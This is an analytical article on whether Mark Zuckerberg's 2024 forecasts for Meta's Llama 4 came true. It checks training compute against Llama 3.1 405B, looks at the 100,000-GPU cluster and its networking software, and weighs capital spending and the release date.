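# Zuckerberg's 2024 forecasts for Llama 4: ten times the compute, a 100,000-GPU cluster and an early-2025 release

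## What Zuckerberg said, and what would count as right

Llama 4 is a family of AI models from Meta, which released the first two on 5 April 2025. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told investors what to expect on two of the company's quarterly earnings calls in 2024. On 31 July he said how much computing Llama 4 would need and how good Meta wanted it to be. On 30 October he described the chips Meta was using to train it and gave a rough release date.

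Zuckerberg was roughly right about the release date but wrong about the compute. Going by Meta's published figures, the largest Llama 4 model took closer to one and a half times Llama 3's compute than ten times. The cluster forecast is harder to check from outside, though the only Llama 4 job whose size Meta gave in its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), used 32,000 chips, not 100,000. Llama 4 also did not become the industry's leading model. Meta never released the largest version, Behemoth, and the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood, in notes titled *Llama 4*, attributes this to poor performance.

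How far off any of this was depends on what Zuckerberg actually said, which was more hedged than the versions that circulated afterwards.

### Compute, chips and clusters

Meta launched Llama in February 2023 as an open-weight family, meaning that anyone could download and modify the trained models (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*). (Meta's current models are called Muse.) The most important model for the July call is Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Meta released it on 23 July 2024, eight days before Zuckerberg spoke, and described it in *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) as the first open model to rival the best closed ones.

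Training adjusts those numbers by running the model over a great many tokens. A token is a unit of training data, roughly a word fragment or a piece of an image. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is one floating-point operation (a single addition or multiplication, say). If every token passes through every parameter, a standard approximation is six operations per parameter per token: two while the model makes its prediction, four while the training program works out the correction. Llama 3.1 405B saw 15.6 trillion tokens, so

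6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is also the figure that Meta's researchers gave in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Ten times that is 3.8 × 10²⁶.

Meta trained the 405B model on Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor, or GPU, built for this sort of arithmetic. Nvidia gives the chip's theoretical peak as 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format BF16, and twice that in an 8-bit format. Real training runs well below the peak because chips sit idle until data arrives or other chips finish their work. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that repeats Meta's own figures, puts the training of the 405B model at 30.84 million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. Dividing the training FLOP by those hours gives an average of about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, roughly a third of the BF16 peak.

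A cluster is a set of chips networked so that they can work on one job. A training run is a job that trains one model, using all or part of a cluster. In March 2024 Meta (2024) announced two clusters of about 24,000 GPUs each, of the design it used for Llama 3. The 405B run used a little over 16,000 chips, so even the largest run Meta had described by then did not use all of either cluster. At that size, the run's 30.84 million GPU-hours comes to about 80 days. The company's whole stock of chips was far larger. Meta was aiming for 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, as part of a total equivalent to nearly 600,000 H100s when its other hardware was included. It is easy to shift from one of these quantities to another, and people did so on the July call.

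### The July call

Zuckerberg discussed Llama 4 while explaining how Meta decides how much infrastructure to build. He said that work on the model was only just starting. In Meta's transcript, *Second Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024), he predicted that the compute needed to train it would "likely be almost 10x more than what we used to train Llama 3", and that later models would need even more.

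That sentence has two qualifiers, "likely" and "almost", and two analysts dropped both within the hour. Doug Anmuth of J.P. Morgan repeated the figure as ten times the compute. Ross Sandler of Barclays went further, multiplying the 16,000 H100s behind Llama 3.1 by ten and asking about a Llama 4 trained on 160,000 GPUs. But ten times the compute doesn't require ten times the chips, since a run can also last longer or use each chip more efficiently. Zuckerberg left the numbers to Susan Li, the chief financial officer, who spoke about the flexibility of data centers and neither confirmed nor corrected the 160,000. That number is Sandler's, and Meta shouldn't be held to it. Goldman (2024), in *Meta's AI spending spree is just fine with Wall Street*, printed Zuckerberg's sentence with both qualifiers.

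In the same passage Zuckerberg said of Llama 4 that "we're aiming to be the most advanced in the industry next year". He had just called Llama 3 competitive with the most advanced models, and later on the call he compared Llama 3.1 with the top closed models. So "the industry" includes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and being the best model available for download would not have met that aim.

Zuckerberg also said it was hard to predict what models several generations out would need. Given that uncertainty and the time it takes to build data centers, he said, "I'd rather risk building capacity before it is needed, rather than too late". That day, Meta had raised the bottom of its forecast for 2024 capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly servers and data centers) from $35 billion to $37 billion and kept the top at $40 billion. According to Goldman, the shares rose about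 4% the next day.

### The October call

Hays (2024) reported in *Meta tops revenue targets but warns of 'significant' cap ex spending* that Meta's shares fell almost 3% in after-hours trading on 30 October, as the company promised to keep spending heavily on AI. Zuckerberg conceded on the earnings call that the build-out was "maybe not what investors want to hear in the near term".

In Meta's *Third Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024), Zuckerberg said that Llama 4 was "well into its development" and that Meta was training the models "on a cluster that is bigger than 100k H100s". He did not repeat the tenfold compute figure. He added that the cluster was bigger than anything he had seen reported for other companies, so the claim doesn't cover unreported clusters. DIGITIMES, a technology trade paper, read the comparison as a reference to Elon Musk's xAI, which reportedly had a cluster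 of 100,000 chips.

The planned cluster was consistent with the July forecast. At the per-chip speed Meta achieved when training Llama 3.1 405B, 100,000 H100s would take about 130 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run with ten times the compute was therefore feasible if Meta used most of the cluster for one model for about four months. Zuckerberg did not say in his October remarks that Meta would do so.

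Zuckerberg expected the smaller Llama 4 models to be ready first, "sometime early next year". He promised "new modalities, capabilities, stronger reasoning, and much faster" (a modality is a kind of input or output, such as images or speech). When Anmuth asked about new functions in Meta's assistant, Zuckerberg said he was deliberately holding back detail on what Llama 4 would add.

Zuckerberg's October date covers only the smaller models, so Meta did not miss it by failing to release Behemoth, the largest. That failure does count against his July aim, and perhaps against the compute forecast.

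### Four kinds of statement

It would be a mistake to give all of these one mark, because they aren't all predictions.

The compute figure and the date are forecasts, so they can be checked against what happened. Since Zuckerberg said "almost 10x," eight or nine times the compute would make him right, five would be a respectable miss, and two would be a plain failure. He also said "likely," so a single miss doesn't prove his confidence was misplaced, though that defense gets weaker the further off the result is. He was forecasting his own company's behavior. Meta could make the number come true by deciding to, or make it false by changing its plans, so a miss need not mean that anyone misjudged the technology. He also had a reason to lean high, because Llama 4's need for compute was part of his case for the spending.

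Zuckerberg's promises about what the smaller models would do are also forecasts, but vague ones. Any model that accepts images could count as having "new modalities" if its predecessor handled only text. Readers can at least compare test scores to judge "stronger reasoning".

Unlike the compute forecast, Zuckerberg's statement about the cluster described what Meta was doing on 30 October 2024, so whether it was true depends on the facts that day. A small training run the following spring wouldn't make it false, nor would its accuracy make the compute forecast right.

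"Most advanced in the industry" was an aim. Whether Meta reached it matters to anyone who invested because of it, but falling short wouldn't show that Zuckerberg believed something false. The preference for building early is even less like a prediction. It is a choice to risk idle chips rather than make a model wait for chips, and a sensible policy like that will sometimes leave chips idle. Li said in July that Meta could switch training capacity to running its AI products or ranking posts and ads. Building too early would therefore cost less than it seems, and Llama 4's success or failure alone can't show whether the policy was wise.

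Both calls also opened with the standard legal warning that results might differ materially from forward-looking statements, and that Meta had no duty to update those statements. A wrong forecast still counts as wrong despite the warning. But because Meta had no duty to update its forecasts, its later silence about the tenfold figure isn't evidence that the figure still stood.

### What to settle before looking at the results

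The baseline for the tenfold forecast should be the 405B model, which Meta released in July 2024, rather than the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models it released as Llama 3 that April. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, published the week before the call, uses "Llama 3" for the 3.1 models throughout. It also measures growth between generations by the flagship, whose pre-training (the main, data-heavy stage of training) took almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2. Using the 70B model as the baseline would be a strained reading, and it would make the target much lower. That model took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the same six-operations rule, so ten times its compute is only about 6 × 10²⁵, which the largest Llama 4 model comes fairly close to.

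**Which Llama 4?** The two models that Meta released, Scout and Maverick, are mixtures of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a later set of technical notes, lists 109 billion parameters for Scout and 400 billion for Maverick, but each token uses only 17 billion in either model. These active parameters determine the compute per token. Maverick has about as many total parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, but takes about a twenty-fifth as much compute per token to train. Behemoth, which Meta only previewed, has 288 billion active parameters. The flagship comparison is between Behemoth and the 405B, which is also the comparison most favorable to Zuckerberg.

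**One run, or the whole effort?** "The amount of compute needed to train Llama 4" could mean the largest run, or everything that went into the family, including experiments and abandoned attempts. The public figure for the final Llama 3.1 runs is 39.3 million GPU-hours across all three models. The 405B accounts for 78% of that, so including the smaller models changes the baseline little. Meta has published no total for experiments in either generation, so outsiders can't check a forecast that includes them. The runs also overlap somewhat, because Meta used Behemoth as a teacher while training Maverick, and part of the work behind the released model therefore happened in the unreleased one. The largest single run is the best test available, though Zuckerberg may have meant the larger total.

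Read strictly, early 2025 perhaps ends with the first quarter, on 31 March. In ordinary speech it probably includes April but not June. "Ready" is vague too, because a model can be ready inside a company for weeks before anyone else sees it, but outsiders can observe the release date.

| Statement | Kind | Test | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 will likely need almost ten times Llama 3's compute (July) | Forecast | FLOP of the largest Llama 4 run against 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*; parameter, token and chip figures in the launch post from Meta |
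| Llama 4 is to be the industry's most advanced model in 2025 (July) | Aim | Standing against the best models of 2025, closed ones included | Independent benchmarks and user rankings |
| Better to build capacity too early than too late (July) | Policy | Whether chips were there when Meta needed them, and what spare ones did | Capital expenditure; Meta's later accounts of how it used its data centers |
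| Meta is training Llama 4 on a cluster bigger than 100,000 H100s (October) | Report of present fact | Whether such a cluster existed and was training Llama 4 on 30 October 2024 | Meta's engineering publications; outside reporting on its data centers |
| The smaller models will be ready early in 2025 (October) | Forecast | Release date of the first Llama 4 models | The launch post from Meta |
| They will bring new modalities, stronger reasoning and more speed (October) | Forecast | Comparison of the released models with Llama 3 | Model documentation; independent tests |

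## Did Llama 4 use ten times Llama 3's compute?

Llama 4 did not use ten times Llama 3's compute, at least based on the figures Meta has published. Behemoth used about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 1.4 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B, whereas the forecast implied about 3.8 × 10²⁶. Scout and Maverick, the Llama 4 models people could download, used far less than the 405B.

Meta gave no compute totals when it launched Llama 4, so these numbers come from applying the six-operations rule to the model sizes and token counts it published. The rule is accurate to within several percent. The inputs for Behemoth are less certain than that, but they would have to be badly wrong to account for a sevenfold difference.

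### Why six operations, and why only active parameters

A prediction costs two operations per parameter because the chips do one multiplication and one addition for each. The correction costs about twice as much, because at every layer the chips must calculate both the change to the parameters and the error signal for the layer before. In general form,

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens.

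Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) set out this estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They deliberately left out part of the compute used for attention, the step in which a token draws on the tokens before it. By their formula, the missing part would add about 4% for Llama 3.1 405B in its main stage of training, which is too little to matter here.

Maverick's expert layers send each token to one shared expert and one of 128 others. The remaining 127 do no arithmetic for that token in the forward or backward pass, so the compute estimate excludes their parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, also counts only active parameters, using 13 billion for Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion in total.

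For Behemoth, the answer depends on which parameter count goes into the formula. The total count overstates the compute, because Meta's chips never performed most of the operations it implies. Meta gives that total as nearly two trillion, and using two trillion with 30 trillion tokens yields 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 9.5 times the 405B's compute, which would closely match "almost 10x".

### The estimates

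The baseline needs no such care, because the 405B is a dense model, meaning that every token passes through every parameter. For Behemoth, with 288 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens, the sum is

6 × (288 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The token counts and GPU-hours for the two released models come from NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct*, a catalogue page that reproduces Meta's documentation.

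| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to the 405B | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1 | 30.84 million |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | 30 trillion (assumed) | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 | about 37 million (calculated) |
| Scout | 17 billion | about 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.11 | 5.0 million |
| Maverick | 17 billion | about 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.06 | 2.38 million |

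The weak point in this estimate is Behemoth's token count. Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 Herd*, gives a figure of "more than 30 trillion tokens" for Llama 4's overall data mixture, but no separate figure for Behemoth. If Behemoth trained on that whole mixture, 5.2 × 10²⁵ is a lower bound, because the mixture exceeded 30 trillion tokens and Meta was still training the model on launch day.

Maverick was trained on 22 trillion tokens and Scout on 40 trillion. Behemoth would have used almost exactly the same compute as the 405B if it had been trained on as many tokens as Maverick, and 1.8 times as much if it had been trained on as many as Scout. It would have needed about 220 trillion tokens to reach ten times the compute.

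Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, also puts Behemoth at 5.2 × 10²⁵. It rates the estimate "high-precision" but calls it preliminary because training hadn't finished. The match is reassuring about the method, but it isn't independent confirmation, since Epoch AI also worked from parameter count and dataset size.

### Checking against chips and hours

Meta also reported that Behemoth's training used 32,000 GPUs and achieved 390 TFLOPs (390 trillion operations per second) per GPU. At that speed, the estimated 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 37 million GPU-hours, or about 48 days on all 32,000 GPUs. The estimate is plausible, since the 405B took about 80 days on half as many GPUs. By this estimate, Behemoth used only 1.2 times as many GPU-hours as the 405B.

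The same two numbers also limit how much compute Behemoth could have used by launch, whatever its token count. If Meta had started training on the day of the July call, when Zuckerberg said work on Llama 4 was only just starting, and had kept 32,000 chips running at full speed until 5 April 2025, the run would have reached about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or seven times the 405B. At that rate, reaching ten times would have taken almost a year without a pause. So Behemoth had not reached ten times Llama 3's compute by launch, unless Meta used many more chips for part of the training and didn't mention it.

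Meta trained Behemoth with 8-bit numbers instead of the 16-bit ones it used for the 405B, but gained little speed. Behemoth's 390 TFLOPs per GPU were about 20% of the 8-bit peak, while *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 380 to 430 TFLOPs for the 405B, or 38–43% of the 16-bit peak. If Meta had reached 40% in 8-bit, the same chips could have done about twice as much work in the same seven weeks, but Behemoth would still have used less than three times the 405B's compute.

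The check is stronger for Scout and Maverick, because Meta reported their tokens and GPU-hours separately. Dividing the compute estimated from the tokens by the GPU-hours gives average speeds of about 230 and 260 TFLOPs per GPU, which are slower than the 405B's average of 340 but quite plausible. If Meta had seriously misstated the tokens or the hours, the speeds would probably look implausible.

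The final training runs for the two models, which were all Meta released on 5 April 2025, took 7.38 million GPU-hours together. That is less than a quarter of the 405B's total and close to the 7.0 million Microsoft lists for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Meta's mid-sized model of the year before. Scout took more compute than Maverick despite being the smaller model, and it used about a ninth as much as the 405B.

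### Readings that would help Zuckerberg

The comparison most favorable to Zuckerberg's forecast uses the 70B Llama 3 model of April 2024 as the baseline. Meta pretrained that model on over 15 trillion tokens, so Behemoth used about eight times its compute, which would make "almost 10x" right.

But Zuckerberg's July description of Llama 3 as competitive with the most advanced models fits the 405B much better than the April 70B. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Meta's researchers scored the 405B at 73.3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o at 74.0. The 70B scored 63.4.

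Another way to compare the models is to adjust for Llama 4's efficiency. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, did this in comments on *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models*. Behemoth uses roughly an eighth of its expert parameters for each token, and Nesov estimates that a model this sparse gets about three times as much out of each operation as a dense one. Nesov rounds Behemoth's raw compute to about 1.3 times the 405B's, so its "effective compute" (what a dense model would have needed to do equally well) is about four times the 405B's.

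The factor of three is Nesov's estimate for sparse models in general, not a measurement of Behemoth. Meta also says in its launch post that mixtures of experts give higher quality for the same training budget. But Zuckerberg was telling investors how much infrastructure Llama 4 would need, and that depends on the raw number of operations. A design that reaches the same quality with fewer operations needs fewer chips. Even with the factor of three included, the increase is four times, less than half of the ten he forecast.

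If Zuckerberg meant the whole effort, the figure would also include compute that Meta hasn't disclosed for experiments, abandoned runs and reinforcement learning (a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good answers). The final runs of Scout, Maverick and Behemoth total about 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To reach 3.8 × 10²⁶, the undisclosed compute would have to be another 3.2 × 10²⁶, five and a half times the three runs combined. At Behemoth's speed, 100,000 H100s would take about 95 days to do that much computation.

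Small experiments could hardly add up to that much compute. The largest of the scaling experiments that Meta described for Llama 3 used 10²² FLOP, and it would take 32,000 experiments of that size. Reinforcement learning on Behemoth would have to use more than six times the compute of its pre-training. Meta called the reinforcement learning large-scale but gave no compute figure for it, and such a ratio would be extraordinary for a model of this kind. The remaining possibility is a giant abandoned run. This isn't absurd, since Meta had announced a cluster big enough for one, but Meta has reported no such run. A fair comparison would also add Llama 3's own experiments and failures to the baseline, which would raise the target. The final runs of the Llama 4 family used 1.3 times the compute of Llama 3's final runs.

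(Meta's launch post does contain two tenfold comparisons with earlier models. One is about the amount of non-English training text, the other about the efficiency of its reinforcement-learning software. Neither is about training compute.)

### Why Meta trained a smaller model

Meta did not explain the gap when it previewed Behemoth. Nesov gives the most developed account, arguing that the Llama 4 people had been expecting was "essentially canceled". On this view, the flagship should have used at least 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to suit a system of 100,000 H100s, but Meta in effect postponed that model to the next generation and gave the name Llama 4 to something more like a Llama 3.5.

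Nesov infers this from public numbers and cites no one at Meta. He also assumes that Meta had promised a single run on the whole cluster. Zuckerberg never quite promised that, though his July and October remarks together made it a natural reading.

Meta may have started the giant run and failed, or never started it. Nesov thinks Behemoth's proportions suggest that Meta designed it at roughly this size. The 405B was trained on about 38 tokens per parameter, which is close to the best use of its compute. A model as sparse as Behemoth should need about three times as many per active parameter, or around 35 trillion tokens in all, which is near the 30 trillion Meta mentioned. If Behemoth had been a mid-sized model that took the flagship's name after a bigger one failed, Meta would probably have trained it on far more data for its size. The argument is clever, but both the factor of three and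 Behemoth's token count are guesses.

A training run of the forecast size was possible by early 2025, because Elon Musk's xAI did one for Grok-3, which came out in February, seven weeks before Llama 4. Epoch AI lists Grok-3 as the first model in its data to pass 10²⁶ FLOP. The database *Compute-intensive models* puts it at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about twelve times the compute of Llama 3's 405B model. That estimate is based partly on training time for a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

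Perhaps Meta was short of data. The scaling law that its researchers fitted for Llama 3 suggests that a dense model with ten times the compute would need about 56 trillion tokens, well above 30 trillion. Nesov doesn't think this is a good reason to stop. A sparse model with 750 billion active parameters, trained on 90 trillion tokens, would use about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which 128,000 H100s could supply in three months. Meta could reach 90 trillion tokens by using the same 30 trillion three times. Nesov cites 2023 experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which training four times on a random quarter of a dataset gave about the same loss (error in predicting text) as training once on all of it.

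Another commenter objected that those experiments used at most 178 billion distinct tokens, about 1/170 of what Meta had, and dense models of up to 9 billion parameters. The experiments also used web text, whereas Meta's mixture included Facebook and Instagram posts, which are often near-copies. Meta might have tested repetition at its own scale and found that it didn't help. Nesov replied that such worries would matter for ten or twenty passes but not for three.

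Nesov probably has the stronger argument about prediction error, though lower error doesn't guarantee a more useful model. Meta also trained the smaller Scout model on 40 trillion tokens, so 30 trillion can't have been a hard limit. Limited data may have made a tenfold run less attractive, but it doesn't explain why Meta stopped at 1.4 times Llama 3's compute.

Meta may have been wary of using a mixture of experts for its biggest run ever. Its researchers had chosen a dense model for Llama 3 to keep training stable, and Llama 4 was the company's first use of the riskier design. Chips may also have been scarce, whatever the size of the cluster. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, wrote in July 2025 that Meta was "going from GPU-poor to GPU-filthy-rich on a per researcher basis", which implies that its researchers had been short of chips until then. Neither point is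 direct evidence about Behemoth.

Meta may also have decided that it could get a strong enough model with less compute. Better methods have since made that easier. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. Nesov, replying to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), pointed out that the largest Claude models could still have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most".

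## The 100,000-GPU cluster and the choice to build early

Zuckerberg's October statement about the cluster was very probably true. Meta later described a single cluster of 129,000 H100s, and the press reported that it was due to be finished within weeks of his statement. It is much less clear how much of the cluster Meta used for Llama 4, though it was big enough for the tenfold run that Zuckerberg had forecast in July.

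### Five emptied buildings

In a September 2025 engineering post, Meta explained how it built a cluster of this size. Each of the two 24,000-GPU clusters it built in late 2023 used all the power available in one data center building, typically the low tens of megawatts. A much larger cluster had to span several buildings. Meta usually builds five or more identical buildings on one site, so its engineers emptied five of them and turned them into one cluster.

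The buildings were running live services at the time. Oladimeji (2025), in *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers*, quotes Yee Jiun Song, a Meta vice president of engineering, as saying that taking down working data centers is "extremely expensive". Meta's staff redesigned the loading docks, built robots to move 1,000-pound racks, quadrupled the networking and dug trenches to connect the buildings. Song said all this work took "a matter of months".

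Neither account says which months. The best evidence on the date is a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Meta had nearly finished the cluster. According to TweakTown's *Meta nearly finished with 100,000+ NVIDIA H100 AI GPU cluster*, The Information expected it to be complete by October or November. TipRanks, summarizing the same report, says the cluster had a little over 100,000 H100s and was meant for training Llama 4.

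So the cluster was finished or nearly finished on 30 October 2024. Zuckerberg said that Meta was already training on it, which could be true even if the last building wasn't ready, because a training job can start on the chips that are available. Meta may have reached 129,000 GPUs only later, but Zuckerberg claimed only "bigger than 100k", which the press report supports.

Whether Meta's cluster was also the biggest reported anywhere depends on how it is compared with Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis. The day before the call, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Ethernet Networking Accelerates World's Largest AI Supercomputer, Built by xAI* (2024) carried Nvidia's announcement that Colossus had 100,000 Hopper GPUs (the H100's chip family). Zuckerberg was right if only installed chips count, perhaps by a small margin. But Nvidia also said that xAI was already doubling Colossus to 200,000, so he was wrong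 if "what others are doing" includes work in progress. Zuckerberg hadn't claimed that Meta was the first to reach this scale, and Tom's Hardware pointed out that Musk had switched on a cluster of similar size in late July.

### Why one job across five buildings is hard

In a large training run, each chip does a slice of the work and the chips exchange results at every step, so one slow exchange can hold up the whole run. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes NCCLX, the software Meta wrote to manage these exchanges for Llama 4. NCCLX builds on NCCL, Nvidia's standard library for communication between GPUs.

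The first difficulty is that delays grow with distance. A message to another rack in the same zone (a block of a few thousand GPUs) has 7 times the delay of one between two chips in the same rack. The delay is 15 times as long to another zone in the building and 30 times as long to another building. The links between zones and buildings also have limited capacity. They could carry only a bit over a third of the data if every chip sent at full speed, up from a seventh in the Llama 3 network.

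Meta's engineers dealt with this partly by arranging the work to suit the building's layout. Chips that must exchange data constantly sit close together, so the longest routes can carry the traffic that is easiest to send while the chips do other work. In one scheme the paper describes, each group of chips trains a full copy of the model on different data, and the groups average their corrections once at the end of each step.

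The same scheme helps with hardware failures, which are frequent with 100,000 chips. In an ordinary setup, one failure stops the entire job. When each group holds a full copy, only the affected group shuts down, and the others keep running without it until a replacement group of about 4,000 GPUs can join.

Start-up time matters because restarts are frequent. With NCCL, a job on 96,000 GPUs needed more than four minutes just to set up communication, which used more than 6,400 GPU-hours at the first start and again at each full restart. Part of the delay grew with the square of the number of GPUs, so engineers working at smaller scales had little reason to notice it. Si and colleagues report that NCCLX made start-up as much as 11 times faster, which would reduce it to a little over 20 seconds.

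Some faults are harder to find because nothing breaks. ZenML's *Scaling AI Network Infrastructure for Large Language Model Training* (2025), a summary of a talk by two Meta network engineers, describes a job on 8,000 GPUs that ran 30% slower in one of the data centers it used. The problem didn't appear in smaller jobs, and no obvious metric pointed to it. One cause was a network card's firmware settings, which differed from those in the rest of the fleet. The other was Meta's own monitoring software, which was slowing the network cards.

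### What ran on the cluster

According to the NCCLX paper, Meta built the software for Llama 4 and tested it on about 100,000 GPUs. The paper does not show that Meta trained Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs, though its title might suggest that.

Even the start-up time for 96,000 GPUs doesn't show that 96,000 real chips ever trained a model together. To study start-up without tying up the cluster, the engineers ran the communication code on ordinary servers that each imitated 32 GPUs, so 3,072 servers could stand in for about 96,000 chips. This is a sensible way to find bottlenecks.

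Two other details are better evidence of large runs. The paper lists memory savings for Llama 4 pre-training on 64,000 GPUs, twice the number Meta reported for Behemoth. It also mentions in passing "production runs up to 100k GPU". But elsewhere it calls the runs behind the memory figures "llama4-like", and it doesn't specify which model ran at either size, for how long, or whether the run finished. These could equally have been trials lasting a few hours or serious training runs.

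ZenML goes further, reporting that Llama 4 training began on 32,000 GPUs and grew to about 100,000 in the same workload. If that's right, Meta did use most of the cluster for one Llama 4 job. But ZenML's summary is second-hand and omits which Llama 4 model was trained and when.

It's also hard to fit a long run of that size into the published numbers. At Behemoth's reported speed, 100,000 GPUs would get through all of its estimated compute in about 15 days. Either the large phase was short, or it came after the April launch (when Behemoth was still training), or it was for something Meta never described. The first two seem likelier to me than a big secret run, if only because Meta would have left less out of its public account.

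Meta had enough hardware for the forecast run. If all 129,000 chips had worked at Behemoth's 390 TFLOPs per GPU, they would have performed 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the 405B's compute, in about 87 days. A run started at the end of November 2024 would have finished in late February. Meta reported the 390 TFLOPs figure for a job on 32,000 GPUs, and a job spread over five buildings would probably run slower, but the speed could have dropped by 30% and the run would still have ended by the launch on 5 April. The calculation assumes that Meta used the chips for nothing else all winter.

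*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 16,000 chips for the 405B run, and the new cluster had about eight times as many. Running all of them for about as long as the 405B run took, at a similar speed per chip, would have used about eight times the compute. That is close enough to Zuckerberg's July forecast of "almost 10x" to suggest where it came from. He may have been describing Meta's planned capacity and assuming the next flagship would use all of it. This is a guess, but it would explain why his hardware forecast was nearly right even though his forecast for the training run was far off.

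### The case for building early

The five emptied buildings partly support Zuckerberg's July argument about long lead times. Meta wanted a large cluster sooner than it could put up new buildings, so it closed working ones, which is roughly the consequence of being late. Being late isn't fatal, at least for a company with data centers to spare, because Meta still had its cluster within months. Meta kept improvising with its next large cluster, Prometheus, for which it was combining existing buildings with weatherproof tents and space in neighboring facilities.

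Susan Li told investors that Meta had two protections against building too much. According to Meta's transcript of the July call, the company was keeping sites at different stages of development so that it could speed up if demand rose without committing as much money to later years. It could also move training chips to other work, though using them to rank posts and ads would require some changes, such as more general-purpose computing and storage.

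The second protection is weaker than it sounds. Meta's engineers wrote in the September 2025 post that ranking systems and language models need different things from their hardware. They also complained that having so many kinds of equipment makes work difficult to move and leaves machines underused. Some of the money also went into things that only a giant job needs, such as the trenches full of fiber between five buildings, which add little for a ranking system that runs on a few thousand chips.

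Still, the chips in this cluster were a small part of Meta's capital spending. The Information put their cost at more than $2 billion, while Meta's capital expenditure for 2024 came to $39.2 billion, within the $37–40 billion range it had given in July. Even if half the cluster had gone unused all winter, we could infer little from that about the rest of the spending.

### Short of compute, or too much of it?

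Meta's spending kept growing after Llama 4. The company first forecast $60–65 billion for 2025 and spent $72.2 billion, according to its full-year results. In January 2026 it forecast $115–135 billion for that year, about three times what it had spent in 2024.

Spending more doesn't prove that the earlier capacity was needed, but Meta's executives have consistently described a shortage. On the January 2026 earnings call, Li said that demand for computing inside the company had grown even faster than supply, and that Meta would probably remain constrained through much of the year. This is some evidence of need, since the alternative was to tell investors that Meta could slow down, but it isn't conclusive. Teams that don't pay market prices for chips will nearly always want more of them, and a shortage in 2026 doesn't show that Meta made good use of 129,000 H100s in the winter of 2024–25. Meta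 has published no utilization figures that would show whether it did.

Investors mainly objected that the costs came well before the returns. On the July 2024 call, Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked what guardrails Meta had to ensure a healthy return. Li answered that Meta could already measure strong returns from AI in ranking and advertising, but didn't expect its generative AI products to earn meaningful revenue that year. Zuckerberg said that making money from the assistant itself would take years. By October, Li was warning that depreciation (the yearly charge for equipment as it ages) would push up costs in 2025.

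On Meta's October 2024 call, Zuckerberg replied that the opportunity was large and that AI was already producing results. Better recommendations had raised the time people spent on Facebook by 8% that year, and on Instagram by 6%. He was also pleased that Meta had built more than it expected at the start of the year. But the gains he cited came from recommendation systems, so they justify owning a lot of GPUs much better than they justify connecting 129,000 of them for a language model.

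Zuckerberg defended building early more fully a year later, on the October 2025 earnings call. He said that if the most optimistic hopes for AI took longer to come true, Meta would use the extra computing in its core business, and that in the worst case it would stop building for a while and grow into what it had. He also said outside companies had been asking to buy computing from Meta. Meta hadn't sold them any, but could if it overbuilt. The shares fell 11% the next day, though the same results included a tax charge of almost $16 billion, so investors weren't reacting only to the data centers.

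The option to sell spare chips limits Meta's loss from building too early, provided that other companies are still short of chips when Meta has too many. If demand for AI disappointed across the industry, Meta's rivals would also have spare chips, and prices would fall just when Meta wanted to sell. Building early is therefore a reasonable bet if Meta has misjudged only its own needs by a year or two, but Meta is much less protected if the whole industry has misjudged demand.

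## The release date and the reception

In October 2024, Zuckerberg forecast a release "sometime early next year", which was about right. Meta released Scout and Maverick on 5 April 2025, five days after the first quarter ended, which is late only on the strictest reading of his forecast. The models beat Llama 3 on several tests but were far from leading the industry, and a dispute over one advertised score damaged their reputation within days.

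### The date

Zuckerberg still sounded on schedule in January. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025), he said that a model called Llama 4 mini had finished pre-training and the larger model and the reasoning models were "looking good too". He gave no new date. Neither of the models Meta released in April was called mini, so it's unclear which model he meant or whether Meta released it.

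By then or soon after, Meta's internal schedule was slipping. Huang (2025), in *Meta Nears Release of New AI Model After Performance Hiccups*, reported for The Information that Meta had delayed the release at least twice and might delay it again. Huang's two unnamed sources said Llama 4 had done worse than Meta hoped on technical benchmarks, particularly in reasoning and math. Meta also worried that it was worse than OpenAI's models at humanlike voice conversation.

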